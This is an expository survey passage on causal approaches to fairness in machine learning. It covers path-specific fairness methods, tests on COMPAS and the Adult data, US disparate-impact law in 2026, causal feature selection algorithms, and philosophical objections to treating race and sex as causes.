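Nabi and Shpitser applied this approach to the Adult income data. They treated the direct effect of sex and all its effects through marital status as unfair, and allowed the remaining effects through education and work. In the unconstrained model, changing a woman's sex to male along the unfair paths multiplied her odds of a high income by 3.16. When they restricted this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect, accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent. Leaving sex out of the model kept accuracy at 82 percent but did not remove the unfair effect.

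An accuracy of 72 percent is low for these data, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76 percent of the time. A likely reason is that the method predicts new people's incomes from only their sex, age and nationality. Their marital status, education and jobs come from the actual world, not the fair one, so the method averages over the values these features could take in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser think that ignoring some information is unavoidable, because using it as effectively as possible would be discriminatory.

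The method also requires the unfair effect to be identifiable. If a hidden factor prevents this, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that factor, calculating bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. The last option works only if the effects along those paths have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel and leave the unfair effect intact. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling it "redefining success".

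### Correcting each person's features

Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging discards useful information about each person. They correct the features that the attribute affects unfairly instead of constraining the model's parameters. To do this, they apply the earlier three-step counterfactual calculation only along the unfair paths, setting the attribute to a baseline value there.

The choice of baseline can affect decisions. If the verbal section is unfair, the correction takes four points from every woman when men are the baseline, or adds four points to every man when women are. Both versions rank applicants in the same order, but with a fixed cut-off of 75, more applicants get interviews under the second.

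Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on Berkeley admissions data that they had altered to favour men and disadvantage women. Because the alteration affected both sexes, neither could serve as the baseline, so they averaged over the two. A model using department and sex predicted 71.6 percent of the decisions correctly, a model using department alone predicted 67.9 percent, and the corrected model predicted 67.1 percent. The corrected model should be compared with the department-only model, because the model that also used sex gained its extra accuracy by reproducing the added discrimination. For the same reason, part of the accuracy that Nabi and Shpitser lost may not have been worth keeping.

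On the Adult data, with the same features and unfair paths, the corrected model was 80.2 percent accurate after 8,000 training steps. That compares well with 72 percent, but the result depends on when training stops. If the model's equations fit the data poorly, the inferred background factors can absorb some of the influence of sex, so Chiappa and Gillam penalize any dependence between those factors and sex. After 20,000 steps with this penalty, accuracy had fallen to 74 percent, which they describe as no better than a dummy classifier.

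### Effects that move to a permitted path

Blocking one path can increase the effect along another, as in the earlier example of the two equally valuable degrees. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint carries this risk because, in a linear regression where only the direct path is unfair, it amounts to leaving out the sensitive attribute.

Chiappa and Gillam's correction avoids the problem in that example because their model learns the reviewers' direct bias before removing it. This works only if the model correctly separates the influence of gender from that of degree, which is harder with more complicated data.

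Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, point out that earlier work on path-specific fairness places no limit on effects along permitted paths. They propose that the attribute's effect on the prediction along a permitted path must equal its effect on the actual outcome along the same path. In the degree example, the model fails this requirement because gender affects its predictions through degree but did not affect the reviewers' scores that way.

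This rule is reliable only if the recorded outcome is itself fair. If managers undervalued a degree because women usually studied it, the ratings would already contain an effect of gender through degree, and a model that reproduced this effect would still satisfy the rule.

### A range from statistical to predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim use their rule to relate two criteria that usually can't both hold. *Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires predictions to contain no information about the attribute. Predictive parity requires them to capture everything the attribute reveals about the outcome. Predictions satisfy predictive parity if they accurately estimate each person's chance of a positive outcome from the attribute and all the other features.

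The criteria between statistical parity and predictive parity depend on *business necessity*, the legal idea that an employer or lender may use a factor its work requires, even if groups differ on it. For each of the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity, someone decides whether business necessity covers it. If it does, that part must be the same size in the predictions as in the outcome. Otherwise, it must be zero in the predictions. This leads to statistical parity if business necessity covers none of the parts and predictive parity if it covers all of them. A developer can also permit some mediators and forbid others, which gives intermediate criteria. The impossibility result still holds, but choosing between the criteria becomes a series of decisions about which paths to allow.

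Permitting more paths can narrow the gap. Mediators contributed $5,126 to the earnings gap between male and female government employees described earlier, and confounders contributed −$1,675. A model predicting earnings would have a gap of $5,126 if business necessity covered only the mediators, but $3,451 if it also covered the confounders.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to COMPAS, the tool that scores criminal defendants in Florida. They imagined a court that allowed racial differences arising from age and sex, which they treated as confounders, but forbade direct effects of race and effects through criminal record and the current charge. They compared the tool's predictions with recorded reoffending within two years, and with new predictions from data adjusted to remove the forbidden effects. The table shows how many percentage points each part contributes to the gap between non-White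 and White defendants, with 95 percent margins. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-White defendants.

| Part of the gap | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Through record and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden parts, while the adjusted predictions show no clear effect on either. Both sets of predictions pass on the part due to age and sex, which does not differ significantly from the outcome in either. If the court had also allowed effects through criminal record, the adjusted predictions would have been about five points too low on that part, and COMPAS would still have been 2.7 points too high.

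The direct effect is not enough to support Plečko and Bareinboim's conclusion that COMPAS violates the ban on disparate treatment, because Nabi and Shpitser report that the tool does not take race as an input. The direct effect of six points may instead come from inputs missing from the analysis, such as family history. A court would have to judge those inputs before it could call the effect unfair.

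In a second experiment, Plečko and Bareinboim trained models under four definitions of business necessity. The model trained under the definition that permitted nothing came closest to statistical parity and furthest from predictive parity. The model trained under the definition that permitted both the mediators and the confounders showed the reverse and predicted more accurately. The other two models fell in between and differed mainly in whether the effect through criminal record was permitted, since age and sex contributed little.

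### How American law divides the question

American discrimination law has two main doctrines, and they treat cause and disparity differently. Under *disparate treatment*, the sensitive attribute must have caused the decision. Nabi and Shpitser cite *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 appeals court decision in which the question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. They interpret this as a question about the direct effect, because keeping everything else the same means holding the mediators fixed.

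Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a worker must first show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, but the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination.

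A comparison of group rates therefore starts such a case but does not decide it. The employer's defence loosely resembles an argument that a feature is a resolving variable. However, the worker must show that the practice caused the disparity but need not show that race or sex caused the feature, so a feature that merely correlates with race can be enough. Definitions of path-specific fairness also lack an equivalent of the final step, in which a permitted feature becomes unacceptable because a less harmful one would serve as well.

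### Federal and state positions in late 2026

Federal agencies now largely oppose the disparate-impact doctrine. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had interpreted the law's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally. According to the opinion, the doctrine covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

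The opinion also presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and requires only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. This is closer to the benevolent viewpoint, while the older approach, which makes the employer justify a disparity, is closer to the skeptical one. Under the opinion, workers must also show that the practice itself, not external factors, caused the disparity. An employer could argue that unequal schooling is an external factor, which would make it harder to challenge a test score that schooling had affected.

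In October, the EEOC announced a vote to rescind its guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records, which race can affect through policing. It had already sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule in which the health department ended its use of disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 29 October for removing or narrowing three longstanding lending protections.

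The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states take the opposite position. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they maintained in September 2026 that disparate-impact liability remains constitutional and enforceable. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Under their guidance, whether a disparity is justified depends on the context, so the needs of a particular business or profession may justify a disparity in hiring.

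The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. An employer whose model satisfies the federal agencies may therefore have to justify the model's disparities to a state or a rejected applicant.

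## Choosing features with a causal criterion

An employer that has decided which effects of gender it accepts can use that decision to choose a model's inputs. Researchers call this causal feature selection, but the term usually means choosing features that predict well, without regard to fairness.

### The Markov blanket

Ordinary causal feature selection looks for the label's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these variables, no other variable adds information about the label. In the hiring example, degree subject and test score are direct causes of the manager's rating. Suppose a good rating and long service both make promotion more likely. Promotion is then in the blanket as an effect of the rating. Length of service is also in the blanket, because someone promoted after a short time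 probably had a good rating.

Moraffah and colleagues expect this kind of selection to make hiring fairer, for example by favouring applicants' skills over the prestige of their university. But the blanket is defined without reference to the sensitive attribute, so it can include that attribute and features affected by it. Gender affects degree subject and test score, and through them the rating and promotion, so the blanket contains at least three affected features. If managers mark women down, gender is a direct cause of the rating and is in the blanket too.

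*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* uses simulated data to separate the goal of predicting an outcome from the goal of making it independent of group membership. Some features in the data influence both group membership and the outcome, while others influence only the outcome. The latter help predict the outcome, but adjusting for them does not make it independent of the group. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested several standard statistical feature selection methods and found that their effect on fairness depended on the causal relationships in the data.

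### Keeping only unaffected features

The strictest causal rule is to use only features that the sensitive attribute does not affect. This is Kusner and colleagues' first way of building a fair predictor. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives a logical version, which requires that a classifier can be written as a function of variables that no chain of arrows connects to the sensitive attribute.

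This is slightly broader than dropping columns. The fair insurance formula, 500 + 100(X − 2A), uses both race and liking for red cars, but it equals 500 + 100U, so it depends only on aggressiveness (U). Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, accept that features affected by the sensitive attribute can balance out in this way, but exclude them because the equations needed to balance them generally can't be tested.

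The number of features the rule leaves depends on the data. In the hiring example it leaves none. Zuo and colleagues generated random causal graphs and found that in about one in ten, almost every variable was affected by the sensitive attribute. But in data on 395 school students, they classified only four features as affected by sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time.

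### Testing features without a graph

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, allow some affected features and don't require a causal graph. The analyst only has to name the resolving variables. Their criterion is *interventional fairness*, which Babak Salimi and colleagues proposed in 2019. If V stands for the resolving variables, it requires

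P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a), do(V = v)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′), do(V = v)), for all a, a′ and v

Setting V from outside blocks every effect that passes through it, so any remaining effect of the attribute is unresolved. The criterion compares probabilities for whole groups, so it is weaker than counterfactual fairness. The earlier two-coin hiring rule satisfies the criterion, even though changing an applicant's attribute would always change the decision.

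Galhotra and colleagues' method, SeqSel, sorts the candidate features in two phases:

1. Accept a feature if it is independent of the sensitive attribute given some of the resolving variables, or given none.
2. Accept a remaining feature if it is independent of the label given all the resolving variables and the features accepted in phase 1.

SeqSel rejects all other features. A feature accepted in phase 2 may reveal the sensitive attribute, but it adds no information about the label, so the most accurate classifier does not need it.

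Consider a graph with five variables: gender, degree subject, a programming exercise, career breaks and the manager's rating. Gender affects degree subject and career breaks. Degree subject affects the exercise, and both of these affect the rating. The firm treats degree subject as resolving. With invented numbers, women and men differ as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exercise | 52% | 68% |
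| Engineers who passed | 80% | 80% |
| Humanities graduates who passed | 40% | 40% |
| Took a career break | 40% | 10% |
| Engineers who took a break | 40% | 10% |
| Humanities graduates who took a break | 40% | 10% |

Phase 1 accepts the exercise because women and men with the same degree pass at the same rate. It does not accept career breaks, because their rate differs by gender even among people with the same degree. Phase 2 compares people with the same degree and exercise result. If 70 percent of engineers who passed get good ratings whether or not they took a break, and ratings also don't differ by break for any other combination of degree and result, SeqSel accepts career breaks. If managers mark people down for breaks, so that only 50 percent of engineers who passed and took a break get good ratings, SeqSel rejects the feature.

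The outcome depends on the firm's judgement about degree subject. If the firm treated no variable as resolving, SeqSel would reject all three features.

A faster version, GrpSel, tests features in groups. If a group passes, GrpSel accepts every feature in it. If not, it splits the group at random into two halves and repeats the process on each half. With one failing feature among 1,000, a phase takes about 20 tests instead of 1,000. On the German credit data, GrpSel needed 81 tests and SeqSel needed 525. The saving was much smaller on one version of a medical dataset, where GrpSel needed 390 tests and SeqSel needed 420.

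### The guarantee and the results

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier that can be built from the selected features and the resolving variables is interventionally fair. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. It also assumes that the classifier works the same way after an intervention and that the label does not affect any other variable.

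Features from phase 2 are safe only if the classifier is optimal. Galhotra and colleagues report that several of these features contributed to their trained models' predictions. They present this as a practical benefit, but it means the proof doesn't cover those models.

The method can also reject safe features. Suppose a technical family background makes people more likely both to study engineering and to pass the exercise. Because fewer women study engineering, the women who do may come from technical families more often than the men who do. Women and men with the same degree would then pass at different rates, and SeqSel would not accept the exercise in phase 1. The exercise is still safe, because gender would have no effect on it if an intervention fixed everyone's degree. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that identifying such features would require interventional data.

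They tested the method on four real datasets. The table shows how much information the label and the model's prediction contain about the sensitive attribute once the resolving variables are known. They proved that a value of zero for the prediction guarantees interventional fairness.

| Data | Sensitive attribute | Resolving variables | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | Race | Arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0 |
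| German credit | Age | Account status | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | Race | Prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 | 0 |
| Adult | Gender | Working hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Models with the selected features were 83 to 84 percent accurate on the medical data and 73 to 76 percent accurate on the German credit data, depending on the significance threshold for the tests. Models with every feature were more accurate but had the largest differences in error rates between groups. Models with only the resolving variables were fair but much less accurate. When Galhotra and colleagues changed how strongly the attribute influenced the label in the test data, the difference in error rates stayed at zero with the selected features, while methods that modify the training data did worse.

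The Adult result is less impressive than it looks, because the resolving variables include education, occupation and working hours, which are probably the main routes by which gender affects income. The method therefore permits most of the effect before it tests any feature. The predictions still contain a third of the remaining dependence.

### Selection without resolving variables

Ling and colleagues object that there are no clear criteria for choosing resolving variables, and that whether a feature passes can depend on the choice. Their method, FairCFS, avoids the choice by using two Markov blankets, one for the label and one for the sensitive attribute. It selects only from the label's blanket, which contains the features needed for prediction. Of these, it keeps a feature outside the attribute's blanket if the feature is independent of the attribute given that blanket. It keeps a feature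 in both blankets if the feature is independent of the attribute given some other members of the attribute's blanket.

In theory, the first of these tests excludes nothing, because every variable outside the attribute's blanket is independent of the attribute given the blanket. In the five-variable graph, gender's blanket consists of degree subject and career breaks. FairCFS drops degree subject, which gender affects directly, but keeps the exercise, which gender affects through degree subject. A model that selected everyone who passed the exercise would select 52 percent of women and 68 percent of men. FairCFS in effect treats the attribute's whole blanket as resolving, although no one has judged whether those variables are acceptable.

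Ling and colleagues compared FairCFS with eight other selection methods on seven datasets. The table shows how logistic regression results changed when they used FairCFS instead of CFS, which keeps the label's whole Markov blanket.

| Data | Records | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 72.7% → 69.8% | 0.108 → 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.6% → 57.2% | 0.241 → 0.035 |
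| Credit card customers | 30,000 | 80.6% → 77.9% | 0.026 → 0 |
| Law school | 20,798 | 89.2% → 89.0% | 0.006 → 0 |
| Open University | 21,562 | 68.6% → 68.0% | 0.013 → 0 |
| Students, mathematics | 395 | 91.9% → 91.9% | 0.130 → 0.136 |
| Students, Portuguese | 649 | 92.8% → 92.8% | 0.060 → 0.057 |

FairCFS probably had a gap of exactly zero on the credit card data because the model predicted no default for anyone, which would not be a success. About 77.9 percent of the customers did not default, so that prediction would give the same accuracy as FairCFS and no gap. The zeros for the law school and Open University data probably have the same explanation. With a different classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, FairCFS's accuracy on the credit card data fell to 37 percent, compared with 71 to 72 percent for the methods that ignore fairness. Ling and colleagues explain that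 this dataset had more features with what they call a "direct impact" on gender, so FairCFS removed more features and lost important predictive information.

On COMPAS, the gap narrowed substantially, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points. SeqSel came between the two, with 63.0 percent accuracy and a gap of 0.104. FairCFS did not narrow the gap for the 395 mathematics students, which Ling and colleagues attribute to statistical tests being unreliable in small samples.

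Two methods from 2024 extend this approach to data in which features arrive one at a time. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (2024) builds separate local graphs around the label and the sensitive attribute, and tests whether each new feature is strongly relevant, redundant or irrelevant to each of these two variables. A redundant feature is one that other features make unnecessary, and the method can bring such features back when removing others has lost too much information. In the five-variable graph, this would bring back part of gender's influence if the method removed degree subject because of its link to gender and replaced it with the exercise.

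*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) also updates the two blankets as features arrive. Its proof treats features as free of sensitive information if they are independent of the attribute given the attribute's blanket. FairCFS uses the same condition, so the exercise would pass here too.

### When the graph is only partly known

Zuo and colleagues instead try to recover the causal graph and then keep only the features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect. Data alone usually can't determine the direction of every arrow in the graph. For example, gender could influence degree subject, which in turn influences the exercise. The chain could also run in reverse, or degree subject could influence both gender and the exercise. In all three cases, gender and the exercise are correlated overall but independent given degree subject, so the data can't show which case is true.

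The method sorts features into those the sensitive attribute affects in every causal graph consistent with the data, those it affects in none, and those it affects only in some. A strict version, Fair, uses only features that are unaffected in every graph. FairRelax also uses those affected only in some.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the uncertainty disappears if the analyst knows that no other variable in the data causes the sensitive attribute. In the example, the arrow between gender and degree subject must then run from gender to degree subject. The other arrow must run from degree subject to the exercise, because if both arrows pointed at degree subject, gender and the exercise would be uncorrelated. Under this assumption, every feature is either definitely affected or definitely unaffected by the sensitive attribute, even if the directions of some other arrows remain unknown.

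The versions were compared on 100 random graphs of each size, and some comparisons allowed the attribute to have causes. Unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when the attribute changes.

| Model | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
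| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| Unaffected features in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Fair | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

With ten variables, Fair's error was 83 percent higher than that of the model with all features. Even with the true graph known, the error would have been 71 percent higher, so most of the increase came from the strict rule itself rather than from not knowing the graph. However, these simulations started from the correct set of possible graphs, so they leave out the errors an analyst would make in learning that set from data.

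For the school students, Zuo and colleagues learned the graph from the data, assuming that no other variable causes sex. The fair model's error in predicting mathematics grades was 3.51, compared with 3.49 for the model with all features. Its measured unfairness was zero because Zuo and colleagues simulated the counterfactual students from the same learned graph, in which sex cannot change any feature the fair model uses. If sex does affect one of those features but the graph lacks that arrow, the simulation will not include the effect.

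The method also assumes that the data contain all common causes and have no selection bias. Later methods keep the first assumption but relax other requirements. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) starts with unaffected features and resolving variables, which guarantee interventional fairness. It then adds other affected features to improve accuracy and limits their unfair effect during training.

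Learning a graph over many variables takes many independence tests, and their errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* needs far fewer tests because it groups the variables into clusters, such as physical test scores or medical results, and learns only the arrows between clusters. Several cluster graphs may still fit the data, so the method estimates the attribute's effect in several ways, at least one of which is right for the true graph, and penalises the model for the largest estimate. The analyst has to choose clusters that do not influence each other in a circle.

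*CausalPre* (2025) changes the training data instead of choosing among features. It relies on the result that if every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the label passes through a resolving variable, any reasonable classifier trained on the data will be fair in the sense that the attribute affects its predictions only through resolving variables.

### Models trained on synthetic causal data

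Some recent models require neither a causal graph nor feature selection. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. Each model produced two versions of a dataset, one in which a sensitive attribute influenced the features and labels and one with that influence removed. Given the first version, the network learned to predict the second version's labels. The trained network can make predictions on a new dataset without further training once a user indicates which column is the sensitive attribute.

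In the law school and Adult data, the attribute's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, and its accuracy was close to an unrestricted model's. Changing the attribute moved any one person's predicted probability by less than 0.05 in the law school data and by up to 0.2 in Adult. These figures depend on causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues assumed for the evaluation. On 600 synthetic datasets, where they knew the true effects, most of the large errors occurred in datasets with fewer than 250 records.

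FairPFN handles only one binary sensitive attribute. In the law school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. FairPFN also assumes that no other variable causes the sensitive attribute, and it behaves like an ordinary classifier when this assumption fails. It removes the attribute's entire effect, so a user can't exempt a resolving variable.

Causal training data alone do not make a model fair. TabPFN, an earlier network of this kind, also learned from artificial causal models, but its training did not remove the effects of a sensitive attribute. Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, found that TabPFN predicted better than simpler models but was only moderately and inconsistently fairer.

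In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network, FairTFM, for group criteria instead. They penalised it during training when its internal representation of a person revealed the sensitive attribute. Across 120 tasks based on American census surveys, FairTFM reduced group gaps by 32 to 75 percent compared with the strongest model of this type without a fairness penalty, and accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percent. FairPFN also narrowed the gaps somewhat, but FairTFM combined accuracy and group fairness better. Kenfack and colleagues caution that the two networks differ in size and training data, and that FairPFN was not designed for group criteria. They did not test whether FairTFM removes the attribute's causal effect.

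### What independence tests miss

Methods such as SeqSel accept a feature in phase 1 when a test finds no clear evidence that it depends on the sensitive attribute. With a small sample, the test misses more of the features that the attribute affects. Suppose gender affects a characteristic so that 50 percent of women and 55 percent of men have it. With 395 people, about half of them women, a test at the usual threshold of 0.01 would detect the difference only about 6 percent of the time. With 30,000 people, it would almost always detect it. Several such features can each pass the test and still reveal gender when a model combines them.

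A stricter significance threshold makes this worse because the method then needs stronger evidence to reject a feature. Galhotra and colleagues found similar results for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05.

Tests can also wrongly discard harmless features, which reduces accuracy but not fairness. In simulated data with 1,000 records, SeqSel dropped about 5 features that were independent of the attribute with 500 candidates and about 47 with 1,000. GrpSel dropped none with up to 900 candidates and fewer than 5 with 1,000. This is an advantage only if GrpSel still detects the features that the attribute affects. A test that covers hundreds of features at once may miss a weak dependence in one of them.

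More data do not help a test for linear correlation if the effects of a sensitive attribute cancel out. In the earlier hiring equations, gender's two effects on the test score offset each other, so women and men have the same average score. Fisher's z, one of the tests in *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs*, measures linear correlation, so if it were applied to gender and the test score alone, it would find no dependence in a sample of any size. A more general test, like the one Galhotra and colleagues used, could detect the small difference in shape between women's and men's score distributions if the sample were large enough.

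Testing features one at a time would fail in the two-coin example, where the feature X is 1 when the attribute A and the background factor U differ. If the data include both U and X, SeqSel accepts both because each is independent of A, even though together they determine A exactly. GrpSel would detect the dependence when it tested them as a pair, but it would then split the pair and accept each one.

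Cancellation can also occur within the resolving variables. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) gives equations that, with the variables renamed, produce the following case. Let A be 0 or 1, let F be a candidate feature and let V be a resolving variable:

F = A + noise

V = F + A + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normal with variance one. For someone who knows A and V, A and V − A are equally reliable estimates of F. The best estimate is their average, V/2, which doesn't depend on A. F is therefore independent of A given V, so SeqSel accepts it. But if an intervention fixes V, F still averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so a model that uses F can violate interventional fairness.

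Faithfulness excludes the two-coin example and these equations, because both contain an exact independence that the causal graph does not imply. It does not exclude the hiring test, where gender and the score are dependent and only their linear correlation is zero. Faithfulness also allows near-cancellations, which can cause an independence test to give the wrong result when the sample is small.

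## Objections to causal criteria and the replies

Causal methods of choosing features assume that gender has a definite effect on each feature, that an analyst can identify that effect, and that keeping it out of decisions improves them. Critics dispute all three assumptions, and the most basic dispute is over whether race and sex have such effects at all.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

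Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to causal graphs that treat gender and degree subject as separate variables joined by an arrow. They argue that what women and men typically study, and which careers they aim for, are part of what gender means in a society. On this view, gender partly consists of these features, so it can't cause them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare gender with religion. A causal graph could have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Mass on Sunday, believing in the resurrection and accepting that the Pope is infallible. An analyst could then imagine sending all Catholics to a Jewish service on Saturday while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and its other effects. They reply that Catholicism would then be a different religion. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, and a researcher can describe such a person to an employer,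 but Mass still helps make Catholicism what it is. They call this relation *constitutive*. A cause comes before its effect, whereas constituents make up a thing at a given moment, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to *modularity*, the assumption that an intervention can change one mechanism in a graph and leave the others as they were. The calculation of Maria's chances as a man relied on modularity, because it changed her gender and kept all the other equations. Dividing the effect of sex on admission at Berkeley into a direct part and a part through choice of department also relies on it, because the division assumes that sex would have the same direct effect even if women and men chose the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if people stopped seeing mathematics as a male subject, being a woman would itself mean something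 different.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, put the objection in four steps:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her to be treated worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

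Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. She concludes that researchers can't first measure discrimination as a causal effect and then ask whether it is wrong. They need a theory of what the racial categories consist of and a moral theory of how to treat people given those categories. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) applies the criticism to path-specific methods, which still change race at the top of a causal graph and trace the effects downwards. In 2021, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart also questioned the use of counterfactuals about social categories in machine learning.

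The objection weakens counterfactual fairness more than demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness depends on what Maria would have studied if she were a man, so it has to separate her gender from her degree. Demographic parity needs only a record of who belongs to which group, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think any debate about fairness should start by asking what the groups are.

Silva dismisses a simpler version of the argument as an "old favorite zombie". In that version, no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all. That conclusion doesn't follow, but rejecting it does not answer the argument about modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the features help define the category, which would be a problem even if there were only one such feature.

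### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

A common reply is to study the perception of race instead of race itself, as experiments that swap names do. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to résumés, and those with typically White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, add that an analyst must specify what changes the perception and when. They estimated the effect of perceived race on police decisions after a traffic or street stop. If officers' perception changed before the decision to search, being perceived as Black instead of White raised the chance of a search by 5.5 percentage points and of an arrest by 8.2 points. If it changed only before the decision to arrest, the effect on arrests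 was 3.9 points. The second estimate takes the search decision as given, so it leaves out any discrimination in deciding whom to search.

The same pattern appeared in 100,000 simulated job applications. As the interview became more biased, the effect of gender measured from before the interview grew, but the effect measured from after it stayed the same.

Starting the analysis at an earlier point captures more discrimination but requires stronger assumptions. The comparison is valid only if no unrecorded factor influences both the perceived attribute and the later decisions. A later starting point makes this assumption more plausible, because the analyst can adjust for everything recorded up to then.

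This reply makes the causal question clearer but gives up the objection to features shaped by the attribute. In Rahmattalabi and Xiang's framework, any feature that was fixed before the decision-maker perceived the attribute counts as legitimate. An employer who first learns an applicant's gender from a résumé could therefore use degree subject freely, even if gender had influenced the applicant's choice of degree. Rahmattalabi and Xiang accept this consequence, arguing that American law generally doesn't hold an employer liable for earlier discrimination in education if the employer's criteria serve real business needs.

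It may also be impossible to change perceived race and nothing else. A name that makes a prosecutor think an arrestee is Black may also change the prosecutor's guess about the arrestee's neighbourhood or criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine what they describe as the predominant view in causal research, that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race. According to Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), they argue that such associations are partly what makes a cue racial.

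### Letting other traits vary with race

Leavitt rejects the assumption, shared by many critics and defenders of causal methods, that studying an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. His example is a French study that compared a Muslim and a Christian job applicant, both of Senegalese origin. The study isolated the effect of religion by holding origin fixed, but the public debate in France is mainly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither.

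Leavitt defines a range of effects for a decision-maker who could receive either of two files. At one end, the files differ only in race. At the other, their remaining contents differ as they typically do between the two groups. Suppose prosecutors charge arrestees at the following invented rates:

| | Black arrestee | White arrestee |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in a poor neighbourhood | 60% | 55% |
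| Arrested in a rich neighbourhood | 35% | 30% |

With the neighbourhood held fixed, the effect of race is 5 percentage points. Now suppose that 80 percent of Black arrestees and 20 percent of White arrestees are arrested in poor neighbourhoods. The average charging rates are

Black: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55 percent

White: 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 percent

The effect of race when neighbourhood varies with it is therefore 20 points. Leavitt shows that one randomized experiment can estimate both effects, so the choice between them depends on the question, not on statistics. He reanalysed an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge political candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when everything else was equal, but they did show one when other traits varied with ethnicity.

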